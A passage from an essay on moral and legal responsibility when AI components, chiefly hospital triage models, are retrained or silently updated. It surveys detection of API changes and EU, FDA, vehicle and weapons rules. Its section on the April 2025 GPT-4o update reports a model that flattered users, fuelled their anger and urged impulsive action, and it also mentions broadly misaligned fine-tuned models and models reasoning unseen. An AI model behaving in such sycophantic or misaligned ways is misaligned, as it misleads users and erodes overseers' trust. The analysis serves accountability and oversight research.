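They infer that the harmful fine-tuning did not rotate the honesty direction. The result shows that the old direction could still be used to control the fine-tuned model, but it does not exclude a moderate rotation. If the direction had turned by 45 degrees, a push along the old one would still have about 71 per cent of its strength along the new one (cos 45° ≈ 0.71). Steering also raised honesty well above its original level while leaving many misaligned answers, so it did not simply restore the original model.

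Zhang and colleagues measured how fine-tuning shifted a model's activations on training prompts and on unrelated test prompts, and found moderate to high overlap between the two sets of shifts. Much of what the model learned from the narrow task seems to have affected its processing of other questions in similar ways, which may help explain why narrow training can have broad effects. A supplier that checked only a few familiar circuits could miss such a general shift.

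Researchers cannot yet fully compare two large models. Lindsey describes complete understanding of a network's mechanisms as a long-term aim, and says Anthropic's interpretability team has shifted away from it towards more immediate safety work. Reading a model's written reasoning is not a reliable substitute, because models can solve some problems without writing out their reasoning. Mythos 5.2 is much better at this than earlier Claude models.

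### Two senses of "mechanism"

Neural network researchers and philosophers of responsibility use the word "mechanism" differently. Prakash and colleagues use it for part of a network's computation, such as the circuit that tracks what is in each box, while Fischer and Ravizza use it for the kind of process that actually leads to a person's action. When a clinician acts through a triage system, that process may include many circuits, the hospital's software and the clinician's judgment.

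Evidence that fine-tuning reuses circuits doesn't establish the transfer premise, because the larger process could change while the circuits stayed the same. If a hospital stopped asking nurses to check low-priority patients, for example, it would reach its decisions differently even though every weight in the model was the same. A change to a circuit also might not change the kind of process, because Fischer and Ravizza don't require mechanisms to match in every microdetail.

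Interpretability researchers want to know how a network produces an answer, and a circuit can explain this equally well for good and bad answers. A circuit that reliably detected patients' postcodes would be a mechanism in the interpretability sense whether the model used the postcodes to find the nearest clinic or to discriminate. Researchers assessing guidance control need to know whether the whole process would have led to a different decision if there had been sufficient reason for one.

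### When circuits persist and conduct changes

Suppose the June triage model still contains the circuit that the January model used to detect breathlessness, and the circuit still works for patients of every age, but during retraining the model has learned to ignore its output for patients over 75. This change would resemble the wrappers that Jain and colleagues found. On the functional view, the mechanism has changed because it no longer responds to the same reasons, while on the strict view it changed as soon as the weights did.

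If detecting breathlessness counts as recognising a reason, the fault is in what Fischer and Ravizza call reactivity rather than receptivity, because the model still recognises the reason in older patients but no longer acts on it. This is a generous use of "recognise", since a circuit can carry information about a symptom without that information serving as a reason for anything. But if we accept it, trained models raise a difficulty for Fischer and Ravizza's claim, made about people, that reactivity can't be selective, since this model would react to breathlessness in a patient aged 60 but not in one aged 80.

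Even if the circuit has survived intact, the old verdict should not stand for older patients. If it has survived, engineers may need only a little retraining to restore the response, but unwanted behaviour can survive in the same way. If a supplier suppressed a harmful rule without removing it, a later update on an unrelated subject might bring the rule back. Certifiers would have reason to check for this by giving a copy of the model some harmless extra training and repeating the tests.

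### When conduct stays the same and circuits change

In the reverse case, the January and June models give the same answers in every test but arrive at them differently. If they would also agree on every possible input, they are one mechanism on both the functional view and the revised strict view, which defines a version by its complete set of responses. Someone who thinks a mechanism is the way an action comes about could still count two. This disagreement would matter little for most responsibility judgments, since both models would be responsive to exactly the same reasons.

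In practice, no one can test every input. If a patient's record contained only 20 symptoms, each either present or absent, there would be 2²⁰, or 1,048,576, possible combinations. Testing 1,000 of them would cover less than 0.1 per cent. Certifiers rely on the untested cases being similar to the tested ones, partly because the same internal process presumably handles both.

Internal evidence can therefore help the hospital decide how far to rely on old test results, even if it doesn't prove that the mechanism is the same. If researchers found that the June model still used the January model's circuits for breathlessness and chest pain, and that these circuits had the same influence on priority, the hospital would have some reason to extend the January results to cases that nobody had retested. If the circuits had changed, equal scores on the old test would be weaker evidence that the models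 behave alike, and the hospital would need to test new cases on which they were likely to differ. In the outbreak, the most useful cases would probably have been older patients with respiratory disease.

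## Updates that users are not told about

People can compare two versions of a component only if they know it has changed. A hospital that doesn't know about an update has no reason to retest. It is therefore unclear whether anyone still has guidance control when a component has changed but the people relying on it believe it hasn't.

### The corrected fuel gauge

The fuel gauge that Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven describe always reads 10 per cent too high, so it tracks the fuel only for a crew that knows to divide each reading by 1.1. Suppose a mechanic corrects the gauge overnight without telling anyone. The next morning, it shows the true amount, 1,000 kilograms. A crew used to the old error divides by 1.1 and concludes that the tank holds about 909. If the flight needs 950, the crew refuels unnecessarily.

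That mistake only costs money, but correcting a gauge that used to read 10 per cent too low could cause a crash. With 900 kilograms in the tank, the corrected gauge shows 900. A crew used to dividing the reading by 0.9 think they have 1,000 and set off on a flight that needs 950. In both cases, the correction helps crews who didn't know about the error but misleads those who had learned to allow for it.

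Tracing can fail here too. The mechanic knows that the gauge is now accurate but may not know that the crew adjust its readings, and the crew don't know about the repair. In that case, nobody understands what will happen when this crew flies with this gauge. If the mechanic knew about the adjustment and said nothing, the mechanic would meet the tracing condition and be to blame for the result.

The same thing can happen in triage. Suppose a model sorts 1,000 patients and makes 100 errors, all among the 150 patients with chronic lung disease. The nurses know this, so they judge those 150 patients themselves and make only 10 errors. An update reduces the model's errors to 60, of which 20 are among the lung patients and 40 are among patients it used to get right. Nobody tells the nurses, who continue as before:

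| | Before the update | After the update |
|---|---|---|
| Model's errors, if used alone | 100 | 60 |
| Nurses' errors on lung patients | 10 | 10 |
| Model's errors on everyone else | 0 | 40 |
| Total errors in practice | 10 | 50 |

The model has improved, but the nurses and the model together make five times as many errors. *A moving target in AI-assisted decision-making* (Hatherley, 2025) cites experiments in which updates disrupted people's understanding of a model and sharply reduced their joint performance with it. Performance recovers as people adjust, but patients may be harmed in the meantime.

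As one remedy, Hatherley considers choosing updates with a high *compatibility score*, the share of the old version's correct answers that the new version also gets right. In the example, the old model was right about 900 patients and the new one is still right about 860 of them, so the score is about 96 per cent. A provider could learn of the 40 new errors this way. The score would be no use for the gauge, because the old gauge gave no correct answers to count. People can rely on a component's errors as well as its correct answers, if the errors are regular.

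### Update opacity

Hatherley calls a related problem *update opacity*. It occurs when experts who inspect a model cannot say why its current version gives a different output from an earlier version for the same input. Most methods for explaining AI decisions don't help, because they explain only the current version's output.

Telling users about an update may still leave the system opaque to them. A clinician may know that an update happened last night and still be unable to say why a patient now gets low priority when a similar patient got higher priority yesterday.

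Ferrario and Hatherley (2026), in *Update Opacity*, argue that whether an update is opaque depends on who is using the system and in what conditions. Users don't need a full causal explanation. They need to understand enough about the change to identify what matters, tell others about it and act on it. This can fail in three ways:

- The information doesn't exist in a usable form, for example because nobody logged the change.
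- It exists, but the user can't get at it in time. It may be in technical documents or scattered across several departments.
- The user has it but can't use it, because it is too detailed, too abstract or too technical.

If there is no log of the change, the people who made it are most likely at fault, but if a log exists and never left the engineering department, the fault may lie with whoever was supposed to pass it on.

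Hatherley considers the objection that this is a double standard, since doctors also change their minds without telling their colleagues. He replies that colleagues can ask a doctor for reasons, that small updates can change a model's answers dramatically, and that a model affects far more decisions than one doctor does. The first reply is weaker for language models, since a clinician can ask one why its advice has changed, though the answer may not be true. The point about scale is more persuasive, because a single update could affect patients in twelve hospitals overnight, not just one doctor's patients.

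### A threshold for telling users

Ferrario and Hatherley propose a rule for deciding which changes to disclose. It uses the trustworthiness profile and level from Ferrario's theory of when AI systems persist.

The provider first separates changes that stay within the limits assessed before approval from those that don't. Changes outside the limits call for reassessment or withdrawal, which is partly a legal matter. For the rest, the provider measures every dimension of the profile and checks that the system's overall level is unchanged. The provider then calculates how far the measurements have moved since deployment. If **m**(*t*₀) is the list of measurements at deployment and **m**(*tᵢ*) is the list after a later update, the rule is:

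disclose the update if Δ(**m**(*t*₀), **m**(*tᵢ*)) > ε

Here Δ measures the distance between the two lists and ε is a threshold chosen for the setting. A simple choice for Δ is the sum of the absolute differences. Suppose overall accuracy rises from 0.92 to 0.93, accuracy for patients over 75 falls from 0.90 to 0.86, and the share of those patients the system recommends for transfer rises from 0.30 to 0.37. The distance is 0.01 + 0.04 + 0.07 = 0.12, so with a threshold of 0.10 the provider must disclose the update. If the profile contained only overall accuracy, the distance would be 0.01 and the provider would not have to tell users about the update.

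Their medical example is an emergency stroke care system that uses brain scans and clinical information to recommend treating a patient on site, transferring them to a specialist centre, or monitoring them. After eight months, a firmware upgrade changes the hospitals' CT scanners, so the provider retrains the model on recent cases. Overall performance improves slightly, but the system now recommends transfer more often for some older patients with moderate stroke scores, borderline recommendations flip more often, and the pattern of overnight alerts changes. None of these changes affects the system's level, so without the further rule the doctors might never hear of them.

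Under the rule, doctors would see a short banner in the triage software with the date of the update and a warning that recommendations for patients over 75 may differ. They could click once to see which recommendations had changed and in which direction. Managers would get a structured summary, and auditors would get the full record. Ferrario and Hatherley also want recipients to acknowledge these notices, so that reviewers can later establish who knew what.

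One weakness of the rule is that it compares each update with the system as first deployed. Suppose an update moves the system well away from its original behaviour, the provider discloses this, and the doctors adjust. A second update then restores the original behaviour. The distance from deployment is now zero, so the rule requires no disclosure, and the doctors are left with adjustments that no longer fit, like the crew whose gauge someone corrected overnight. Comparing each update with the last version that users knew about would be better. Small undisclosed changes would still count cumulatively, because the baseline would move only when the provider told users about an update.

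Ferrario and Hatherley also allow providers to give more weight to deterioration than to improvement when measuring distance. This weighting makes sense for deciding how urgently to act, but the corrected gauge and the improved triage model suggest that users need to be told about improvements too.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

*Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (OpenAI, 2025) gives an unusually detailed account of an update that the company had not properly announced. OpenAI began releasing a new version of GPT-4o to ChatGPT users on 24 April 2025 and finished the next day. The new version was noticeably more sycophantic. It flattered people, and it also validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

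The update combined several changes, including ones meant to make better use of user feedback, memory and more recent data. One change added a training reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Each change had looked beneficial on its own, but OpenAI's early assessment was that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check. In an earlier, shorter account, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI said it had focused too much on short-term feedback.

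The new version did well on most of OpenAI's tests before release, and the small group of users who tried it seemed to like it. None of the tests OpenAI used to decide whether to release a model measured sycophancy. Some expert testers said the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI released it because of the positive results.

By Sunday, OpenAI could see the problem clearly from user feedback and internal monitoring. It changed the model's standing instructions late that night to reduce the harm, and on Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. In less than a week, a user of "GPT-4o" could have talked to the old version, the new version, the new version with different instructions, and then the old version again.

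OpenAI admitted that it had not proactively announced the update, because it expected the effects to be subtle, and that its release notes contained too little information. It promised to announce even subtle updates in future and to treat behaviour problems as reasons to block a release.

A better announcement would have been of limited help, because OpenAI didn't know the model had become sycophantic and would presumably have announced a modest improvement in personality. Still, a user who knew something had changed on Friday would have had a reason to be wary of unusually enthusiastic advice on Saturday. OpenAI's responsibility is clearer, since it knew about the update and had heard its testers' doubts.

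### Detecting undisclosed changes from outside

Many organisations use AI models that a provider runs on its own computers and offers over the internet. The address at which a provider offers a particular model is called an endpoint. Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025) looked for changes in such models by sending the same one-letter prompt, "x", to 189 endpoints every hour for more than four months (*Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*).

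They recorded the probabilities the model gave to the likeliest first pieces of its answer. These numbers fluctuate a little even when nobody has changed anything, because of differences in hardware and in other users' requests. The researchers therefore compared averages over neighbouring 24-reading windows. If *āᵢ* and *b̄ᵢ* are the average log probabilities of the *i*th possible piece in the two windows, and there are *k* such pieces, their measure of change is:

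*S* = (|*ā*₁ − *b̄*₁| + … + |*āₖ* − *b̄ₖ*|) / *k*

They reported a change only if *S* was both large and far above its usual value for that endpoint. In laboratory tests, the method could detect as little as one step of fine-tuning.

They found 37 suspected changes, 34 of them in models that users might expect to stay the same because the weights are public. They found none at OpenAI's 19 endpoints. The overall rate was 0.86 suspected changes per endpoint per year. If changes occurred at random at that rate, an organisation relying on one endpoint for a year would have about a 58 per cent chance of at least one (1 − e⁻⁰·⁸⁶ ≈ 0.58). The true chance depends heavily on the provider.

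When the researchers asked four providers about earlier suspected changes, two didn't reply and two said they couldn't share details. One of these added that it makes changes regularly. So nobody outside the providers can say how many of the 37 involved new weights. Some may have been hardware or software changes that would never affect a triage decision.

*Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (2026) describes a method that needs only the model's answers, not their probabilities. It uses prompts for which two words are almost equally likely to begin the answer. With randomness turned down as far as possible, an unchanged model gives each word about half the time, but even a tiny change in its weights can make one word more likely than the other. An unchanged model would still give the same word in all three repeats of a prompt a quarter of the time, so the researchers used five prompts.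 The chance of this happening on all five is about 1 in 1,000.

Monitoring 53 endpoints for 23 days revealed eight lasting changes. The public changelog of Together AI, which hosts models, confirmed one of them. On 29 January, the company had redirected requests for one Mistral model to an entirely different model with about twice as many parameters. Together AI had technically disclosed the change, but an organisation that didn't read the changelog would have kept using the old name and received answers from the new model.

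Deliberate deception is harder to detect. A provider could secretly send some requests to a cheaper model. *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (2025) warns that such a provider could avoid detection by recognising test questions or mixing the two models' answers at random. Honest providers also alter outputs through undocumented settings and default instructions, as *API-TAIL* (2026) points out, which makes deception harder to identify.

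These methods are most useful for detecting that something has changed. They can't determine whether the change matters for patients, so the hospital would then need to run its own clinical cases again.

### What a model's name guarantees

*Silent Updates* (Abraham and Bucknall, 2026) examined the public documents of nine model providers. All nine offered dated or otherwise versioned model names, and five documented names that let customers stay on one fixed version. Providers also offer aliases, general names that can point to different versions over time. DeepSeek's alias "deepseek-chat" referred to ten successive releases in nineteen months. Only two providers published a central list of the version each alias currently pointed to. None of the seven providers with a comparable chatbot disclosed the dated version behind it.

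None of the nine gave outsiders a way to verify that the model answering their requests was the one described in its safety evaluation, either. Such verification is technically possible. The model-hosting service Replicate identifies each version by a digital fingerprint, so an evaluator can check later that the version is the same.

Fixed versions are eventually retired. According to Anthropic's *Model deprecations*, the company gives at least 60 days' notice before retiring a publicly released model, and requests to a retired model fail. On 23 November 2026, it announced that Claude Opus 4.5 would retire 60 days later, on 22 January 2027. OpenAI says it notifies affected customers by email and in its documentation.

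Even a clear shutdown date can leave users unsure what will change. In *Clarification needed*, a post on OpenAI's developer forum, a customer using a date-stamped version of GPT-5 mini asks whether the shutdown planned for 10 December 2026 covers only that version or the general model name as well. If the general name stayed available, the customer could switch to it and keep the service running, but would no longer be using a fixed version.

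A failed request is inconvenient, but the hospital learns from it that the component is no longer available. If the host instead redirects the request to another model, the service continues and staff may not notice that they are using a different mechanism.

### Who should answer for a silent update

Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven discuss a pilot whose aircraft has an automatic collision-avoidance system. The pilot should check beforehand, or have others check, that the system will let them do what they ought to do. Designers must not make such checks impossible or unduly difficult.

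In the same way, the provider of an AI component has the main duty to record changes, test them and tell the organisation that uses the component, because the provider is usually the only party that knows when a change has happened. Showing that the component still meets its specification doesn't fulfil this duty, since the corrected gauge met its specification too. If the provider decides that an update is too minor to disclose, it is responsible for that decision.

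The hospital knows things that the provider may not, such as which patients the nurses prefer to judge themselves. It should tell the provider about these habits or test new versions with its own staff. It also has to pass notices on to the people on duty, and it can't easily argue that monitoring for changes is too expensive. *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* puts the average cost of hourly monitoring at about 52 cents per endpoint per year. That figure covers only inexpensive endpoints, and a hospital would also have to pay someone to investigate the alarms.

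Nurses and doctors can't be expected to discover an update that others have hidden, but they are still responsible for their own judgment, for reading clear warnings and for reporting behaviour that seems odd. In the stroke example, experienced staff notice the changed overnight alerts almost at once. If they tell nobody, they share some responsibility for what happens next.

Ferrario and Hatherley imagine a case that tests this division. Four days after the stroke system's update, a junior doctor who hasn't heard about it keeps a patient under observation. The patient should have gone to a specialist centre, and deteriorates. The provider can show that the system stayed within its approved limits, and the hospital can show that it trained its staff when the system arrived, but neither can show that the doctor knew about the change.

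The update had made transfer recommendations *more* common for some older patients, so it may not have caused this mistake. To find out, investigators would have to run the old and new versions on the patient's data. If the update did cause it, the doctor had not taken responsibility for the changed mechanism, and so lacked guidance control of the decision to the extent that it depended on the change. The provider and the hospital would then be responsible for failing to tell the doctor about the update, rather than for the doctor's choice.

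### Keeping the version fixed

An organisation could try to avoid these problems by using only fixed versions. Staff would have time to learn how one model behaves, and test results would apply for longer. No changes were detected at OpenAI's endpoints, which is some evidence that a provider can keep models stable for months.

But the world around a fixed model changes. Hatherley gives the example of a celebrity whose rare illness gets so much publicity that many more people get tested for it. A diagnostic model trained when few people sought such tests may then perform worse. In the stroke example, the scanners changed before the model did, and keeping the old model would have meant using it on images unlike those it was trained on. A fixed model also keeps its faults. If OpenAI had been unable to change GPT-4o after release, users would have been left with the sycophantic version.

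Even when a model's weights stay fixed, other parts of the system can change. Abraham and Bucknall found that Microsoft's Azure service applies content filters by default that OpenAI's own service does not, so the same model can behave differently depending on where a customer gets it. A provider could change such a filter without changing the model's name.

When the fixed version is retired, the organisation has to accept a large change at once. Sixty days may be enough to test common cases but not rare ones. A department that sees 200 patients a day would see 12,000 in that time, but only about six with a condition that affects 1 patient in 2,000.

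Fixed versions are therefore more useful for controlling when a change happens than for preventing it. A hospital could keep the current version until it has tested the next one and told its staff. It would need to make an exception for urgent repairs and notify everyone on duty when one takes effect.

### Telling users everything

The opposite policy is to tell users about every change. Suppose a department uses ten AI systems that each update nightly. Staff would receive 300 notices in a 30-day month. If six of these mattered and a busy nurse read one notice in five at random, the nurse would see about one of the six. Hatherley warns that too much information can overload people and lead them to defer to the system out of exhaustion.

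More detail wouldn't necessarily help. Hatherley discusses *update cards*, short documents that describe changes in a model's performance, training data and limitations. They can show a doctor that accuracy has fallen for older patients, but they can't explain why the model has changed its recommendation for a particular patient. Software might eventually generate explanations of such differences between versions, but these would only be approximate and could make people too confident.

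Interrupting nurses with every change could overload them, but that doesn't justify keeping no record. Abraham and Bucknall propose that providers log every change to components such as instructions, filters and routing, whether or not anyone has measured an effect on behaviour. The log would include changes that don't cross a threshold because the profile doesn't measure what they affect. The hospital could name someone to read the log and decide what the nurses need to know, which would be realistic for one person but not for everyone on a night shift.

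## Whether a certificate can cover later changes

With a log of every change, a hospital knows what happened to its system, but someone still has to decide whether the old approval covers the result. Regulators already face this problem with medical devices, cars and other products that change after approval. They did not have Fischer and Ravizza's mechanisms in mind, so their rules bear on guidance control only by analogy. Five sets of rules take quite different approaches:

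| Rules | What triggers reassessment | What may change without it | Who answers for the change |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | An unplanned change that affects compliance or alters the intended purpose | Anything else, including learning that the provider planned and assessed in advance | The provider, or whoever makes a substantial modification |
| US rules on medical devices | A change that could significantly affect safety or effectiveness, or a major change of intended use | Smaller changes, and larger ones that follow an authorised plan | The manufacturer |
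| UN Regulation 156 on vehicle software | An update that affects something the vehicle's approval covers | Other updates, if the manufacturer assesses and records them | The manufacturer |
| Legal reviews of weapons | A new weapon, or a modification that alters a weapon's function | No agreed list | The state, and individuals for their own crimes |
| EU Product Liability Directive | Nothing, because courts act only after harm | Not applicable | The manufacturer, or whoever substantially modifies the product outside its control |

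### Substantial modification under the EU AI Act

Before selling a high-risk AI system in the European Union, a provider must complete a conformity assessment showing that the system meets the AI Act's requirements on matters such as data, human oversight and accuracy. Article 3(23) defines a *substantial modification* as a later change that the provider did not foresee or plan in that assessment, and that either affects compliance with the requirements or alters the system's intended purpose. *Article 43*, in the European Commission's online edition of the Act, requires a new assessment after such a modification, even if the same organization keeps using the system. If a system keeps learning, changes that the provider determined in advance and documented do not count as substantial.

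For most uses that the Act lists as high-risk, the provider assesses its own system without an outside body. The certification verdict that an update could invalidate may therefore be the provider's own.

Ordinary maintenance produces the difficult cases. *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (Schnurr, 2026), a think-tank paper that had support or input from companies including Apple and Microsoft, gives the example of a retailer that uses an assessed system to rank job applicants. The retailer might retrain the system on the past twelve months of applications, which could slightly shift its performance across demographic groups. It might lower the shortlist cut-off in the vendor's settings, without changing code or training data. Or the vendor might replace the underlying language model with a newer one. Whether any of these changes is substantial depends heavily on what the provider wrote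 in the initial assessment, so providers can choose how much room to leave themselves for later changes. In June 2026, the Commission was still preparing its guidelines on the question.

The triage provider could most easily avoid reassessment by showing that it had planned the nightly retraining before January and assessed its limits. It is less clear that the special exemption for learning systems would help, because *Recital 128*, in the Commission's edition, describes these as systems that automatically adapt how they carry out their functions, whereas the provider's staff decided to retrain the triage model. The new explanations are a bigger problem for the provider. The Act requires transparency and human oversight, so the change that made the explanations useless to clinicians, if unplanned, may well have affected compliance even though accuracy was stable.

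The hospital's engineers could have changed the legal position even more by making the hospital the system's provider, perhaps without realising it. Under *Article 25*, anyone who makes a substantial modification to a high-risk system becomes its provider, and the engineers could have done this through an interface built for modifying the system. The original provider loses that role but must supply documentation, describe the system's known limitations and ways of failing, and give technical access for testing. These rules suit a single handover better than a month in which two organisations keep altering the same system.

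General-purpose models, such as the language models inside many products, come under separate rules. Orrick's *Downstream Modification of GPAIMs* (2025) explains that not everyone who modifies such a model becomes its provider, and that the Commission's guidelines do not settle who must ensure compliance when a modification does not create a new model. The guidelines' main test is whether the modification used more than a third of the computing power used to train the original. By that standard, the fine-tuning on insecure code that made GPT-4o broadly misaligned would not have created a new model.

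### The 2026 change of dates

Most of the duties for high-risk systems do not apply yet. The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) postponed the main requirements until 2 December 2027 for uses listed in the Act, including emergency patient triage, and until 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices. A triage tool might fall into both categories. The amendments entered into force on 27 July 2026, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* (2026). The timeline in European Parliament Research's *AI Act*, updated in October 2026, shows the whole Act taking effect in 2028. Article 43 itself was not postponed, but a conformity assessment checks a system against requirements that were.

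Systems in use before the new dates stay exempt unless their designs change significantly, but those intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 regardless. This gives some providers a reason not to improve old systems. For example, a provider who redesigns a triage model to remove a blind spot becomes subject to all the rules, which the provider may avoid by leaving the model unchanged. Ferrario's criterion has a similar drawback, since under it an improvement can end a system's existence.

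### Ferrario's reading of the Act

Recital 128 not only requires a fresh assessment of a substantially modified system but says the system "should be considered to be a new AI system". Ferrario concludes that the Act contains an implicit test of identity over time. The initial assessment sets a baseline of the system's intended purpose and the standards for working properly. The provider then monitors whether the system still meets them, and a substantial modification legally makes it another system. This test resembles Ferrario's own criterion, but the Act gives only a sufficient condition for a system to count as new, and it does not combine the standards into one level that must stay the same.

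The reading fits the recital better than the articles. Article 43(4) requires a system that has already been assessed to undergo another assessment, which seems to assume that the same system still exists. Article 25 likewise refers to the modified system as "that specific AI system" when it relieves the original provider of its role. Recitals can guide how a law is interpreted, but they do not create duties by themselves.

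Guidance on retesting gives a further reason to doubt that "new" means numerically different. Schnurr notes that under the Blue Guide, the Commission's guidance on product rules in general, a manufacturer need not repeat tests on aspects of a product that a modification did not affect. If the modified product were a different thing, nobody could take its predecessor's test results for granted. The law seems to treat a product as new in some respects and not in others. A hospital could do the same by keeping the old results on chest pain and asking for new ones on breathlessness. But it would need evidence that the update had affected only breathlessness, which is hard to get after fine-tuning.

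Ferrario also claims that the Act has no test for whether two systems in use at once are the same. In Ferrario's example, a vendor offers airports two face-recognition systems for border control. They use the same open-source models and passed the same tests, but one is faster and costs much more. The vendor insists they are different products, but the authorities regard them as the same device because passengers are queuing anyway, so the extra speed makes no difference.

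This gap matters most when one of the twelve institutions finds a dangerous fault in its triage system, because the authorities then have to decide whether a recall should include the other eleven copies, which might have different product names. EU rules on medical devices let manufacturers reuse clinical data from an "equivalent" device, but Ferrario objects that terms like "equivalent" are imprecise and apply to whole products, not to the AI components inside them.

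The 2026 amendments come closer to a test. If one unit of a system was lawfully on the market before the new requirements apply, other units of "the same type and model" share its exemption as long as the design remains unchanged. The recital that explains this rule gives no criteria for identifying a type and model. Twelve triage systems with the same architecture and training method might count as sharing a design, but they could still give the same patient different priorities because they have learned from different patients.

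### Change plans for medical devices in the United States

American manufacturers normally need a new review by the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) before they make a change that could significantly affect a medical device's safety or effectiveness. For a component that improves every month, this could mean a new submission every month. In 2019, the FDA proposed letting manufacturers describe in advance how a system would change and how they would control the risks. Congress enacted a version of this idea in 2022 as section 515C of the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act. A manufacturer can now make a change without a new submission if the change is consistent with a *predetermined change control plan* that the FDA has authorised.

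The FDA's guidance of December 2024 describes three parts of a plan:

- a description of the planned modifications, which should be few and specific and should generally keep the device within its intended use;
- a protocol for collecting data, retraining, testing and installing each version, including the results that a version must achieve;
- an assessment of the benefits and risks of the modifications, both separately and together.

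The plan must also state whether changes happen automatically and whether they reach every device or only some. Assessing changes together could reveal joint effects like those in the triage case, but only if one plan covered changes by both the provider and the hospital's engineers.

Another rule in the statute resembles the proposal to compare every version with the certified original. Many American manufacturers obtain clearance by showing that their device is substantially equivalent to an existing one. If the existing device has changed under a plan, they must compare theirs with the version that the FDA cleared or approved before those changes. A plan can therefore permit doctors to use later versions on patients without allowing manufacturers to use those versions as the standard for another product.

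In *Should the Use of Adaptive Machine Learning Systems in Medicine be Classified as Research?*, Sparrow, Hatherley and colleagues (2024) complained that the FDA gave little detail in its 2019 proposal about monitoring after deployment, and that it suggested manufacturers could do the monitoring themselves. Under the current plans, the manufacturer also runs the tests and decides whether each new version has passed.

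### Vehicle updates and weapons that learn

UN Regulation 156, which applies in the EU, Japan and elsewhere, separates approval of a vehicle from approval of the manufacturer's procedure for updating it. The manufacturer needs a certificate, valid for at most three years, for its *software update management system*. Under this system, it must identify which vehicles an update will reach, check whether the update affects safety or anything the vehicle's approval covers, and keep records. If the update affects the approval, the authority must extend the approval or issue a new one.

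Cars can carry an identification number for the software relevant to a particular approval. The manufacturer changes this number only when an update leads to an extended or new approval, so two cars with the same number may run different software. This rule is a working example of the kind of sameness test that Ferrario finds missing from the AI Act. But the regulation defines an update as a package that installs a new version. That definition fits a retrained model that a manufacturer sends to its cars better than a component that learns by itself on the road.

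The main rule for weapons is Article 36 of the 1977 Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions. A state that develops or acquires a new weapon must determine whether international law would prohibit its use in some or all circumstances. The article does not mention later changes. The International Committee of the Red Cross's 2006 guide to these legal reviews extends the duty to existing weapons if a modification alters their function. A weapon that learns could alter its function without anyone deciding to modify it, and states have not agreed how much learning requires another review.

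The US Defense Department's 2023 directive on autonomous weapons requires further testing after changes to a system, including changes that come from machine learning, to check that the system has kept its safety features and still works as intended. Testing after every learned change would make learning during a mission almost impossible, which may be a good reason to stop the weapon from learning before the mission starts.

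A state is responsible for unlawful attacks by its armed forces whether or not it reviewed the weapon properly. Individuals are criminally responsible for their own conduct, and usually only if they acted with intent or knowledge. If a weapon learned to treat ambulances as targets after its review, the state could be responsible for an attack on one even if no individual had committed a crime.

### Liability for products that go on learning

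The EU's Product Liability Directive 2024/2853 applies to products, including software, that reach the market after 9 December 2026. It lets people claim compensation for injury, damaged property or lost data caused by a defective product without proving that anyone was at fault, but it does not set up an approval process.

Under the previous directive, a manufacturer could defend itself by showing that the defect probably did not exist when the product first went into circulation. The new directive removes this defence if the defect comes from software, an update, a missing safety update or a substantial modification, provided the cause was within the manufacturer's control. Courts must also consider a product's ability to keep learning. Under one recital, a manufacturer who designs a product able to develop unexpected behaviour should remain liable for the harm that behaviour causes. Matthias's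 lift manufacturer could therefore no longer escape liability just by replying that the lift had changed its own parameters since installation. However, the directive does not cover financial losses such as those from a missed meeting.

A manufacturer can be liable for a bad update whether or not the update creates a new product, so the distinction matters more for deadlines. The right to compensation normally expires ten years after a product reaches the market, but a substantial modification starts a new period. If a hospital began using a system in January 2027 and the provider substantially modified it in June 2030, the period for the modified system would end in June 2040 instead of January 2037. Under the directive's recitals, continuous learning can cause a substantial modification, so a product could become legally new without anyone altering it.

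### Whether continual learning is research on patients

Sparrow and colleagues argue that debates about updates overlook the earlier question of whether continued learning is research. Medical ethics distinguishes clinical practice, which aims to help a particular patient, from research, which aims at knowledge that applies more widely. They argue that if initially training a medical model is research, then training it further on new patients' data is research too, because the process is essentially the same. The patient would usually benefit just as much from a frozen system, while the learning could benefit later patients.

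The learning also gives manufacturers their own interest in who receives treatment. A patient with a rare condition provides especially useful data, so a manufacturer might encourage doctors to use the system on that patient even when it is not the best choice. Sparrow and colleagues make an exception for devices that learn only for one person's benefit, such as an implant that learns to predict the patient's epileptic seizures and shares nothing with other devices.

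Sparrow and colleagues argue that patients can face extra risk even if a system changes only in ways that a regulator has approved, since regulators demand a plan because there is a risk. Doctors' understanding of a system can also become outdated even if its performance only improves. One objection compares continual learning to quality improvement, in which hospitals study their own work to provide better care, often without an ethics review. Sparrow and colleagues concede that this comparison is more plausible when a system learns from one site's patients to improve care at that site, but they still oppose a general exemption.

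The triage retraining is close to the case they concede, since the provider used the hospital's data to help its patients during an outbreak. If the provider also gave the retrained model to the other eleven institutions, the retraining would be better described as research. An ethics committee would then have to consider consent. Patients in an emergency department often cannot give it, though committees can sometimes waive the requirement.

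Treating continual learning as research would especially restrict shared models. Suppose a model that learns from all twelve institutions gets better for most patients but worse for a minority. Patients in that minority would have taken on the risks and burdens of research that made treatment worse for people like themselves. Sparrow and colleagues think this would be very hard to justify. They suggest letting a small number of devices learn under research rules before other devices receive the results. Most hospitals would then replace their model with a new version occasionally instead of having it learn continually, which is easier to test and to explain to staff.

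The proposal would change what people approve, but it would not make the later models the same mechanism as the first. An ethics committee can approve an activity, with rules about oversight and consent, without knowing what the researchers will find.

### Past control, future control and who must answer

People may use a single certificate to conclude that a past decision was under control, that future decisions will be, and that a named party must answer for them. These conclusions depend on different facts, so a later change can undermine one and leave the others intact.

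Whether a decision was under guidance control depends on the conditions at the time of the decision. An update made after the certificate can therefore affect the answer only if it came before the decision. A later update can still destroy evidence if nobody keeps the old version.

A judgment about future decisions is more fragile, because it makes assumptions about the patients and staff as well as the component. By contrast, the duty to answer often survives even drastic changes in behaviour, but it can pass to someone else when a different organisation makes the change. The table shows how changes made after a decision typically affect the three judgments:

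| Later change | The past decision was under control | Future decisions will be | A named party must answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Provider retrains or replaces the model | Same verdict, and testable if the old version survives | Needs new evidence | Usually the same party |
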